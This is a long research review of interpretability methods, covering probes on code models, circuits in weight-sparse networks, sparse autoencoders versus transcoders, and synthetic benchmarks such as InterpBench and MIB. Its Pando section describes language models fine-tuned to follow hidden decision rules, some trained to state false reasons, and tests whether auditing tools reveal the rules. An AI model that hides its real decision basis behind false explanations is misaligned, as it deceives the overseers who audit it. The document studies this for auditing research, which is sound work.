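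This conclusion seems too strong. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, and each step keeps the label of the latest edit. The program must often be unchanged 25 steps later, so predicting its test results would then require no foresight. The probes might also recognise easy tasks, or use test results that the agent has already read. Shuffling the labels lowered the AUROC to 0.50, but this doesn't control for any of these shortcuts. A stricter test would count only cases where the label changes between the two steps. Silva and colleagues caution that their probes don't show whether the agents use the information.

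### Values already visible in the prompt

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how much a probe can gain from values in the prompt. They ran Python solutions to standard programming problems, recorded the final values of variables, and probed four code models for those values.

The probes on three of the four models scored 2.8 to 3.7 times the 10% accuracy expected from guessing among ten possible values. But picking at random among the candidate values visible in the prompt would be right about 31% of the time, so a probe could score three times the 10% baseline and still do no better than chance. These probes scored only 0.9 to 1.2 times the 31% baseline, and the 95% confidence intervals for all four models included that baseline.

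They also tried to correct models' wrong answers by pushing the activations towards the value the probe had decoded. As a control, they pushed the activations towards a wrong value, which shouldn't help. On synthetic prompts that listed pairs of items, the control behaved as expected in all 18 runs. On executed code, pushing towards a wrong value also repaired answers in every model. Even in the clearest case, the decoded value repaired 49% of errors and the wrong value repaired 33%. Much of the improvement therefore came from disturbing the activations rather than from supplying the right value.

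Probes had similar problems on two other tasks. When objects moved between boxes, probes recovered an object's starting location with 54–87% accuracy but its final location with at most 29%. On a benchmark that asks for a program's output, they recovered the input much more easily than the output. That test was too small to be conclusive, because each model made only 7 to 12 mistakes and the researchers had planned for at least 40.

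Probes did better on Python programs that required a model to track a value not written in the prompt. When the models answered wrongly, probes recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the visible-values baseline. But in 29–41% of these cases the right value was the model's second choice, and the probes never did better than the model's output scores. The probes had found a value the model calculated, but a researcher could also have looked for it in the output.

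A probe may also be able to read a value at a layer where the network cannot yet use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. They trained a linear probe at each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to identify the answer. They also copied the activation from each layer into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and tested whether the remaining layers could produce the answer. On average, the probe succeeded 10.7 layers earlier than this second test did, or about 38% of the network's depth.

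With ten digits and many layers, a probe will sometimes be right by chance, but the main findings held when the probe had to be right at two or three layers in a row. The size of the gap is less certain, because the remaining layers had to work in an unfamiliar context and might have used the activation sooner if the code had still been there.

### Circuits in networks trained on Python

Gao and colleagues looked for the calculation itself in the sparse Python networks whose bracket-counting errors they had predicted. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with `'` or `"`. For each task, they removed as many components as possible while keeping the loss below a fixed target, replacing each removed component's activation with its average. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense networks with a similar loss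 on ordinary code.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. An early MLP produces two signals. One is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive at a double one and negative at a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the "any quotation mark" signal to find the opening mark, then copies the signal for its type. A positive value leads to `"` and a negative value to `'`.

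For nested lists, the core of the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 connections and averages a signal for opening brackets as described earlier. Another circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type.

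Removing everything outside the circuits left performance on the tasks largely intact, while removing only the circuits severely damaged it. These results are unusually detailed, but the researchers chose the three tasks they studied closely because the circuits looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. The quotation-mark components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while those for nested lists have hundreds. The networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. As in other trained networks, nobody knew the correct circuits in advance. Parsing the code can show that a string needs a double quotation mark, but not that this is the only circuit that supplies it.

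A component might also do something else on other code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests this for single weights. The researchers set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to predict where the weight matters. On new text, they checked whether restoring the weight only where the function predicted it would matter recovered most of the lost performance, and whether restoring it everywhere else recovered little.

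In Gao and colleagues' network, 37% of the sampled nonzero weights passed on the text used to write the functions, and 15% passed a stricter test on new text. For Pythia-70m, a small dense language model, the figures were 12% and 0.4%. A fairer comparison is between two networks with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, where 9.6% of weights passed the stricter test in the sparse network and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in these networks lack a short description that works on new text.

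### Habit and the stated rules

An interpreter's output is a correct label for what a program does, but it doesn't show how a model reached its answer about that program. A model may predict that a familiar sorting function returns a sorted list because such functions usually do, without tracing the code. If the function is correct, this prediction matches the result of careful execution. Reversing a comparison in the code changes the interpreter's label but may not change the model's answer.

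*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes executing a program from relying on habit by changing the rules of a small C-like language. Each model received a program and the formal rules, and had to give the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swap familiar operators, so that `+` subtracts and `-` adds. In another, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient script replace the usual operators and keywords. The table shows the percentage of programs that some of the models got right when the rules were written in one of the two notations tested.

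| Model and programs | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped operators | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen 32B, human-written | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| o3-mini, human-written | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, human-written | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro, human-written | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini, computer-generated | 57 | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro, computer-generated | 73 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

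Most of the models could match formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly, so difficulty with the notation doesn't explain the failures. On human-written programs, swapping the meanings of operators generally hurt performance more than using invented symbols, as expected if the familiar meanings interfere. Gemini-2.5-pro largely avoided this on human-written programs but not on the much longer computer-generated ones. The best current models are well ahead of all of these and may follow altered rules more reliably.

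A follow-up seems to show the opposite pattern. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked open-weight models whether a program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. On human-written programs, invented symbols lowered accuracy by a median of 32 points, compared with 19 for swapped operators.

The design of the task probably explains the difference. The programs fall into six equal groups, one valid and five with different errors. Swapping operators changes how to recognise only one error, division by zero, because `*` now means division. The other errors, such as a `break` outside a loop or an undeclared variable, look the same as before. A model that ignored the swap could therefore score about 83%. No model scored above 81%, so the smaller drop is not evidence that the models followed the new rules.

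Neither study looked inside the models, but the same method could improve probing. Suppose a prompt defines `+` as subtraction and asks for 5 + 3. The interpreter's label is 2, but a model that applied the usual meaning of `+` would calculate 8. A probe trained only on the interpreter's labels might then fail, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the activations contain no result. The researcher could train a second probe on the results under the usual rules and compare the two layer by layer. If the 8 appeared in early layers and the 2 only later, the model might be calculating the usual result first and then correcting it. On ordinary programs, both probes would have the same labels, so their success could not show which rules the model had applied.

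## Tests closer to natural language: known grammars, known neurons and planted rules

Unlike Python, English has no complete set of written rules, so researchers who want ground truth for ordinary text have to build it into the text or the model. They have generated text from a grammar extracted from real sentences, trained a language model whose active parts are easy to list, and planted a simple rule in an existing model.

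### A grammar extracted from English

In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) started with 500,000 sentences from BookCorpus that a parser had already annotated with syntax trees. A simple PCFG based on these trees can record that "dog" is a noun and "bark" a verb, but its rule for joining a subject to a predicate can't make dogs more likely to bark than cats. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore used state splitting, an older parsing technique that repeatedly divides grammatical categories into narrower ones and undoes the divisions that barely improve the fit. Five rounds turned 96 categories into 718. The final grammar has 54,497 different words and 2.5 million rules, about 2.2 million of which produce a single word.

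They used it to generate 7.5 million sentences of 6 to 25 words, then trained small transformers on them. This gives ground truth about the data, as with Dyck strings, but with a vocabulary closer to that of real text. It also makes it possible to calculate how well a perfect model would do. The usual measure is perplexity:

- perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each correct word. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 1/64 would have a perplexity of 64. For real English, nobody knows the lowest achievable value. For generated text, it is the perplexity of the grammar's own probabilities.

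Calculating these probabilities for a masked word requires the outside probability β from the inside-outside algorithm. For word w at position i,

- P(w, given the other words) = Σ Pr[A → w] · β(A, i, i) / Σ β(B, i, i)

where the sums run over the categories A and B that could fill the gap. Suppose the surrounding words make a noun nine times as likely as an adjective, and nothing else fits. If 2% of nouns are "dog" and no adjectives are, the probability of "dog" is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

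| Task | Lowest possible perplexity | Best network | Same type of network on the original English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a masked word | 63.9 | 71.1 (DeBERTa) | 41.1 |
| Predict the next word | 183.1 | 192.8 (GPT-2) | 115.0 |

The best networks came within 11% of the optimum for masked words and 5% for next words, although the second figure is based on only 1,100 word probabilities. The last column shows how much the grammar loses. Networks trained on the original 500,000 sentences predicted real text better than even a perfect model could predict the generated text. Real sentences evidently contain clues that the grammar doesn't reproduce, but Jumelet and Zuidema don't determine which ones.

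Jumelet and Zuidema then trained a probe to read each word's part of speech from DeBERTa's activations. They tested it on words that were absent from its training set, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. From about the third layer onwards, the probe was roughly 90% accurate. It tended to do worse on words for which DeBERTa's probability differed more from the grammar's (a correlation of −0.51). They conclude that a competent language model has to represent parts of speech.

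That claim is too strong, because some words may be hard both to classify and to predict. A better test would be to remove the part-of-speech information from the activations and check whether predictions get worse.

A known grammar is especially useful when a tool finds nothing. If a probe fails to find a grammatical rule in an ordinary language model, the probe may have missed it, the model may not have learned it, or fluent English may not require it. When the text is generated from a grammar, researchers know the rule shaped the data, and they can check whether the network's probabilities follow it. If the probabilities follow the rule, the network must respond to it in some way.

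In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) suggests using this corpus to test the methods that score pairs of tokens, and varying the grammar's complexity to see whether explanations become less faithful as the network's predictions get worse. Such a test could help explain why those methods did well on brackets but less well on RoBERTa.

### A language model with known neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, changed the network instead of the text. They trained five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. In each layer, the MLP computes

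- MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, and the top-k step keeps only the eight most active at each token. Row i of V_in is neuron i's key, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to an input. Column i of V_out is its value vector, which the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors.

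This is ground truth about features, as in SynthSAEBench, but in a network that uses the features to predict words. It covers only the MLPs. The network has few active neurons, but its weights are not restricted as they are in weight-sparse transformers, so each neuron can still have many connections. Nobody chose what the neurons respond to, so the researchers had to find out afterwards.

The researchers tested the interpretability of 100 neurons with the same kind of test used for SAE latents. A language model's descriptions predicted whether a neuron would be active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary network with the same loss and 66.7% for one with the same number of neurons. One neuron responds to the lesson at the end of a story, and another to loud noises. The ordinary network with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, so making the neurons this interpretable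 took eight times as many.

As Chanin's shuffled decoders showed, this kind of test doesn't measure what a unit does to the output. To test that, the researchers looked for small groups of neurons that could maintain a prediction with all the others set to zero. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping only eleven neurons preserved at least 95% of that probability, and removing only those eleven reduced it to about a fifth of its original value. Of 16 prompts, 15 had such a group of at most 50 neurons, and the median size was 12.

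These groups are not always necessary. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the word's probability intact, so the model evidently had other ways to predict it.

### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

The known value vectors make it possible to compare SAEs with transcoders. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts a component's output from its input:

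- ŷ = W_out · TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is usually the input to an MLP and ŷ the predicted output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed them for circuit analysis because an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP with a few active latents, so researchers can follow connections from one latent to another.

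Korznikov and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on the middle layer of the main model, giving each 8,192 latents, with eight active. For every true value vector, they found the most similar learned direction and averaged the cosine similarities. Transcoders scored 0.709 and SAEs 0.465. Random directions would score about 0.24.

Even a cosine similarity of 0.709 falls short of recovery, since the two vectors are about 45 degrees apart. The average could also hide large differences between neurons. A transcoder that recovered 62% of the vectors perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest would score about the same.

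The transcoder's predictions were still very accurate, with a squared error of about 1% of the output's squared size, compared with 3.8% for the SAE. The transcoder may have learned the common neurons and missed rare ones, as SAEs did in the artificial data with unequal frequencies. Or it may compute the same output in a different way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) warns of this possibility and compares it to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps. Comparing each neuron's similarity score with how often it is active would help decide between the two explanations.

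The transcoder also has an obvious advantage in this test. Its formula is almost the same as the MLP's, so it could achieve a perfect score by copying the MLP's weights. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the network also meets the SAE's assumptions exactly, because every output really is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. They also repeated the comparison with tools that chose their active latents differently from the network:

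| Type of tool | Active latents | Transcoder's similarity | SAE's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| Top-k | 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK | 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka | 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better every time, which shows that its advantage doesn't require an exact match. But all of these transcoders multiply the input by a matrix, keep the largest results and multiply by a second matrix, as the network does. An ordinary MLP has no top-k step and may have hundreds of moderately active neurons.

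The researchers find the result surprising because the transcoder has to predict an output it never sees, while the SAE receives that output directly. But the transcoder's task is easier in another way. It receives the MLP's input, which determines which neurons are active, and it can calculate them with a matrix and a top-k step. The SAE has to infer the active neurons from the sum of their outputs, and different sets of neurons can produce nearly the same sum, as in the earlier example with three features in two dimensions. Even an SAE with all the correct directions could therefore be unable to tell which ones were active.

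### Are neurons the right units?

The comparison assumes that a good tool should find this network's neurons, which is reasonable if each neuron corresponds to one concept. If several neurons share a concept, an SAE latent that combined them might describe the network better but would score lower. All 35 networks in the study used the same random seed, so it is unclear whether training with a different seed would divide the stories among neurons in the same way.

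Neurons are harder to justify as units of analysis in ordinary networks, and Korznikov and colleagues show one way this could happen. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical neuron in the smaller MLP. One such neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. A correct description of this neuron would have to include several unrelated meanings. But the smaller MLP only learned to imitate another network, so this doesn't show that language models normally develop mixed neurons in this way.

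In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons are better units than many researchers had assumed. They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for latents whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the later layers, such latents often accounted for around half of all latent activity, and for more than half in the Gemma 3 models. Transcoders trained on real text therefore recover neurons, as they partly did in the sparse network, but they recovered few in the early layers.

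The remaining latents varied more between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that only latents matching neurons recur across runs, but their counts don't fully support this. Of the recurring latents, 78% matched neurons in a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, and 48% did in one with a million.

Some of the other latents represent things that single neurons do not. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers checked whether the passage that most strongly activated the selected unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases when the unit was a transcoder latent and for almost none when it was a neuron. Individual neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at high activation levels, but responded to more varied text at lower levels. An answer key consisting only of neurons would therefore be incomplete for these models.

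### Predicting decisions from a planted rule

*Pando* judges tools more practically, by whether they help someone predict what a language model will do. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. The questions were whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request violated a policy. Each question gives ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and condition, but the tree uses only one to four of them. Every copy had to follow its tree on at least 95% of test inputs.

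The researchers also controlled what the models said about their decisions. A third of the copies learned only to answer. Another third learned to add a correct reason, such as "yes, because oversight is low and risk is above 70". The rest learned to give the right answer with a false reason, based on fields their tree did not use. Without this control, a tool might seem to reveal a hidden rule that an auditor could have discovered just by asking the model.

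In the test, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on those inputs, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The tools included:

- ordinary gradients, added up for each field;
- relevance patching (RelP), which modifies the gradients using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation;
- the logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into next-token scores as though they came from the last layer;
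- SAE latents ranked by gradient, with descriptions;
- circuit tracing, which links transcoder latents into a graph from the input to the answer.

The comparisons without internal access were the ten answers alone, the ten answers plus the model's stated reasons, and "tree voting". Tree voting generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers, and takes a majority vote. The first three columns show the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. The last column shows the F1 score (100 is perfect) for how well the written rule identified the relevant fields when the model had learned no explanation.

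| Information | No explanation | Correct reasons | False reasons | Finding the fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
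| Tree voting | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

When the models gave correct reasons, asking them for those reasons worked best. Otherwise RelP worked best, scoring about four to five points higher than using the ten answers alone. Gradient methods, which had returned only zeros on Hao's bracket network, were the only internal tools that helped consistently. The other internal tools never added more than half a point.

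Tree voting, which doesn't look inside the model, makes these gains look smaller. It matched RelP almost exactly on models with false reasons and came within about three points otherwise. It has the unrealistic advantage of knowing that the rule is a decision tree, but its results show that GPT-5.1 did not get everything it could from the ten answers, so RelP may have helped partly by compensating for this.

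RelP's advantage is clearer in finding the relevant fields. For trees that use four fields, it raised the F1 score from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Such a tree has 16 endpoints and up to 15 separate cut-offs. Ten random examples aren't enough to work these out, even for someone who knows the right fields.

The paper also proves a limit on how much any tool could add:

- gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

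Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision beyond the ten answers, the stated reasons and the new input. If I is 0.02, even an ideal user of the tool can't gain more than 10 percentage points.

### Why most of the tools didn't help

A likely reason is that most of the tools showed what the question was about, but not which parts of it affected the answer. For 80 of the car-buying models, the researchers calculated a score for each two-valued field and measured what explained the variation in the scores. With RelP, 56% of the variation depended on whether the field was in the rule and 3% on which field it was. With the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%.

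In one example, the rule was to buy the car if it was used. RelP gave "condition" the highest score, and price scored almost as high. The SAE latents included ones for car brands, models and safety features, which are active whenever someone describes a car. These latents may describe the activations correctly, but they don't help an auditor find the rule.

The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on the original Gemma, before it learned any decision tree. The researchers added general text to the fine-tuning data to keep the models closer to the original, but this did not make the SAEs more useful. They did not retrain the SAEs on the fine-tuned models. The analysis of fields also depended on whether a latent's description named the field, so it could have missed a useful latent with a poor description.

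The type of fine-tuning also matters for circuit tracing. Here, fine-tuning changed only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. The MLPs stayed the same, so the transcoders that replace them still approximated the right functions, but transcoders don't represent the attention changes that introduced the new rule. Rules learned in full training might leave clearer traces in the MLPs.

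The researchers also gave a coding agent, Claude Code, 25.5 hours to find a better way to use the tools. It tried 78 versions, including further uses of SAE latents and attention weights. Its best version relied on the same kind of gradient information as RelP and predicted 80.6% of decisions correctly on new scenarios, compared with RelP's 79.2%.

The planted tree is ground truth only about the data, so a tool could describe the mechanism correctly and still fail because GPT-5.1 couldn't turn the description into a rule. The test also understates what an auditor could learn without any tool, because the ten inputs were random. An auditor who chose the inputs could take one car, change one field at a time, and see which changes reversed the answer.

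## What results on synthetic data imply for natural language

Most of the tools tested on *Pando* didn't help an auditor predict decisions that depended on at most four fields. The paper argues that methods that struggle in such a simplified setting are unlikely to work in real audits. Gupta and colleagues make a stronger version of this argument about InterpBench, their collection of networks trained to follow known circuits. They call it a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method unable to find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reason similarly about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that fail on artificial activations.

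### When a failure carries over

A synthetic test supports conclusions about language models only if it is an easier version of the same problem. Failure on the test then implies failure on the real case, just as someone who can't add two-digit numbers can't add three-digit ones. A small, artificial test isn't necessarily an easier version. In the circuit-discovery method ACDC, for example, replacing activations with values from another input did badly on compiled networks but was the better choice on trained language models.

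InterpBench may contain a similar trap in its networks' very small gradients. An invented calculation shows how these could affect edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient. Suppose the probability of the right answer is

- p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

where g is the network's margin in favour of that answer, and swapping one edge moves g from 10 to −10. The probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, so the edge matters enormously. But the slope at g = 10 is p(1 − p), or about 0.000045, and the estimated effect is 20 × 0.000045 = 0.0009, roughly a thousandth of the true one. Averaging the slope along the whole path from 10 to −10 gives the right result. This may be why EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which does such averaging, was not significantly worse than ACDC on InterpBench, while plain EAP was.

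Small gradients alone can't explain EAP's low score, though. The score depends only on the order of the edges, so dividing every estimate by a thousand wouldn't change it. The gradients must have shrunk more for some edges than for others, for instance because some attention heads had saturated and others hadn't. If so, EAP's failure reflects how the researchers trained the networks, and we can infer little from it about language models.

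*Pando* is also harder than a real audit in some ways, for instance because its auditor couldn't choose the inputs.

Researchers can guard against such artefacts by checking that another method succeeds on the same data. On Korznikov and colleagues' simplest artificial data, for example, top-k SAEs recovered nearly all the features, so the data are unlikely to explain why the other types of SAE failed. When every method fails, the cause is less clear, because the test may be impossible to pass.

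### What a pass leaves untested

Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence, because most of these tests leave out much of what makes language models difficult to interpret. Each InterpBench network carries out one small task, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. When Rai and colleagues fitted a single circuit to a mixture of two tasks, it scored well by combining two mechanisms. A researcher can't mistake two mechanisms for one when testing on a network that has only one mechanism.

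Formal languages also have exact rules, so every point in a Dyck string has one correct stack. In English, "She saw the man with the telescope" has two syntax trees, and choosing between them depends on the situation and on what people usually do with telescopes. A network might represent both readings at once, which would be scored as an error if the probe was trained on a single correct tree. Even the grammar that Jumelet and Zuidema extracted from English leaves out much of the knowledge needed to choose between readings.

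The experimenter also chooses the labels, so a tool can score well by finding variables that somebody has already thought of. Small networks trained on exact rules may contain little else. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes language models as having some legible structure and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics", and suggests that interpretability's successes so far come from the legible part. The post lists other obstacles that formal-language tests rarely include, such as components that compensate when a researcher disables another one, and answers that depend on long chains of sampled text.

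### Adding realism one property at a time

Supporters of synthetic tests can reply that researchers can add the missing properties one by one. They start with a network on which a tool works, add one property, and see whether the tool's score falls. If it does, they know the cause, which they could rarely establish in a language model. Gupta and colleagues propose networks that each contain many circuits, and circuits specified at the level of subspaces instead of whole attention heads.

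This approach is limited because properties may cause trouble only in combination, and nobody has a complete list of them. The ground truth may also become less reliable as networks become more natural. Compression made Lindner and colleagues' sorting network drift from the compiler's labels, and only 8 of the 30 networks that Tan and colleagues trained passed their check.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, made one task more realistic and checked whether their findings about mechanisms still held. They started with associative recall, in which the input lists keys with their values and then repeats one of the keys. The network must supply its value:

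- A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

In associative recall, each value directly follows its key, but language is less regular. The answer to "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" is "John", and a longer sentence could put any number of words between the name and the food. Associative Treecall therefore uses a PCFG to generate the string, and the network has to match parent and child symbols in its tree, which are varying distances apart.

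Researchers compared transformers with state space models, which read a sequence while updating a compact internal state. To locate each mechanism, they corrupted the key, then restored the original activation at a single position before the second layer. If restoring it at the value's position recovers the right answer, the network has stored the key there for later use, which is called induction. If restoring it at the final, repeated key recovers the answer, the first layer has already retrieved the value.

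Most findings on simple recall also held on Treecall. On both tasks, transformers and a hybrid model called Based used induction, while most other state space models that learned the task retrieved the answer within a single layer. The exception was Mamba, a state space model with short convolutions, which are fixed filters that mix each token with the few before it. Mamba failed at simple recall without these convolutions but succeeded with a window of two tokens, just enough to reach from a value back to its key. On Treecall, it learned the task without any convolutions by storing keys at their values, as transformers do, and scored 93.4%, ahead of Based at 92.2%. Simple recall alone would have suggested that Mamba can't perform this kind of retrieval without convolutions.

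The ranking of the models changed too. Based gave the right answer a probability of 98.9% on simple recall, against 90.3% for Mamba, but Mamba matched or beat every other model on Treecall. Distance may not explain the change, because the researchers also cut the vocabulary from 8,192 symbols to 20 and doubled the number of passes through the training data. The grammar also makes some pairs more common than others, so networks can partly guess the answer. Both tasks are synthetic, which the researchers acknowledge is a limitation. They suggest that the Treecall result may explain induction-like mechanisms that others have observed in Mamba models trained on natural language.

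Their first interpretation of Mamba was also incomplete. Restoring activations between layers had suggested that it didn't use induction for simple recall. When they intervened inside the layers, they found that in nine of the ten networks that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about each key to the next key in the list. They decided that this counts as induction.

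### The same methods on language models and a known circuit

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides the most direct comparison between synthetic and natural tests. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. The tasks include naming the recipient in a sentence about giving (IOI), two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

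The circuit track replaces everything outside a circuit C with its value on an altered prompt. It measures faithfulness as

- f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the preference for the right answer over the altered prompt's answer, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. In an invented case, if m is 4 for the full network, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8 = 0.75. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

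- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve. It rewards circuits that do the task well.
- The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1. It is lowest for circuits that behave like the full network.

A circuit can perform well on a task without matching the full model's behavior. On indirect object identification (IOI) in Gemma-2, one method reached a performance ratio of 3.20, which means its circuits favored the right answer far more strongly than the full model did.

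Mueller and colleagues used the InterpBench method to train a six-layer network that does the IOI task with a known circuit. They then measured how well each circuit-finding method ranked the true circuit's edges above the others (AUROC). The table compares those scores with the circuit-model distance on the three language-model tasks where they could run every method.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
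|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Learned mask on edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| EAP, altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
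| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Some results agree across the two settings. EAP-IG with averaging over activations came first on the known circuit and did very well on the language models. In both settings, methods that score whole nodes did worse than most methods that score edges.

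The results disagree most clearly on exact edge patching, which replaces each edge in turn and measures the true effect. It was the best method for GPT-2 but the worst for the known circuit, where it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. It also did badly on Qwen, so the problem isn't limited to synthetic networks.

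The information flow routes method, which makes no interventions, links two components if the output of one closely resembles the input of the other. It tied with one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but did worse than random scores on IOI in Gemma and Llama. This adds to the suspicion that the InterpBench training method makes circuits easy to spot from the activations alone.

The rank correlation between the methods' scores on the known circuit and on GPT-2, calculated from the table without the random scores, is about zero. The known circuit's correlation with Qwen is 0.65 on IOI and 0.55 on multiple choice. GPT-2 and Qwen correlate at only 0.47 when doing the same task. These figures are very uncertain because there are only ten methods, but they give no reason to think the synthetic network is a worse guide to a language model than another language model is.

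The comparison has a serious flaw, because both the network and the score differ between the first column and the rest. EAP with mean values, for example, beat EAP with altered prompts on the known circuit but lost on all three language-model tasks. The faithfulness score uses altered prompts, which favours methods that do the same, whereas the AUROC gives no such advantage. Calculating the circuit-model distance on the synthetic network as well would show how well that score tracks the true circuit, and whether the ranking changes between networks when both are judged by the same score.

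Later entries don't help here, because none was scored on the known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new circuit-discovery methods from three teams. Several improved on the earlier results, and which was best depended on the metric. On IOI in GPT-2, the best reached a circuit-model distance of 0.02, about the same as exact edge patching, but nobody knows how closely the circuits these methods found match GPT-2's mechanism.

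### Variables that may not exist

MIB's other track evaluates methods for finding which part of a model's activations holds a given variable from a proposed algorithm for a task. It tests each candidate part by swapping its values between inputs, as in causal abstraction. Distributed alignment search, which learns linear directions from examples of such swaps, did best overall. For the variable that holds the position of the right answer in Gemma's multiple-choice task, the model's output matched the algorithm's on an average of 77% of swaps, compared with 63% for the best selection of individual activation dimensions and 51% for the best selection of SAE latents.

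A mask trained on the same kind of examples selected both the dimensions and the latents, so the SAEs weren't disadvantaged by a lack of labels. The swaps left the SAEs' reconstruction errors in place, so any part of the variable contained in those errors wasn't swapped. The natural and synthetic evidence agree here, since SAEs also missed many planted features in artificial activations.

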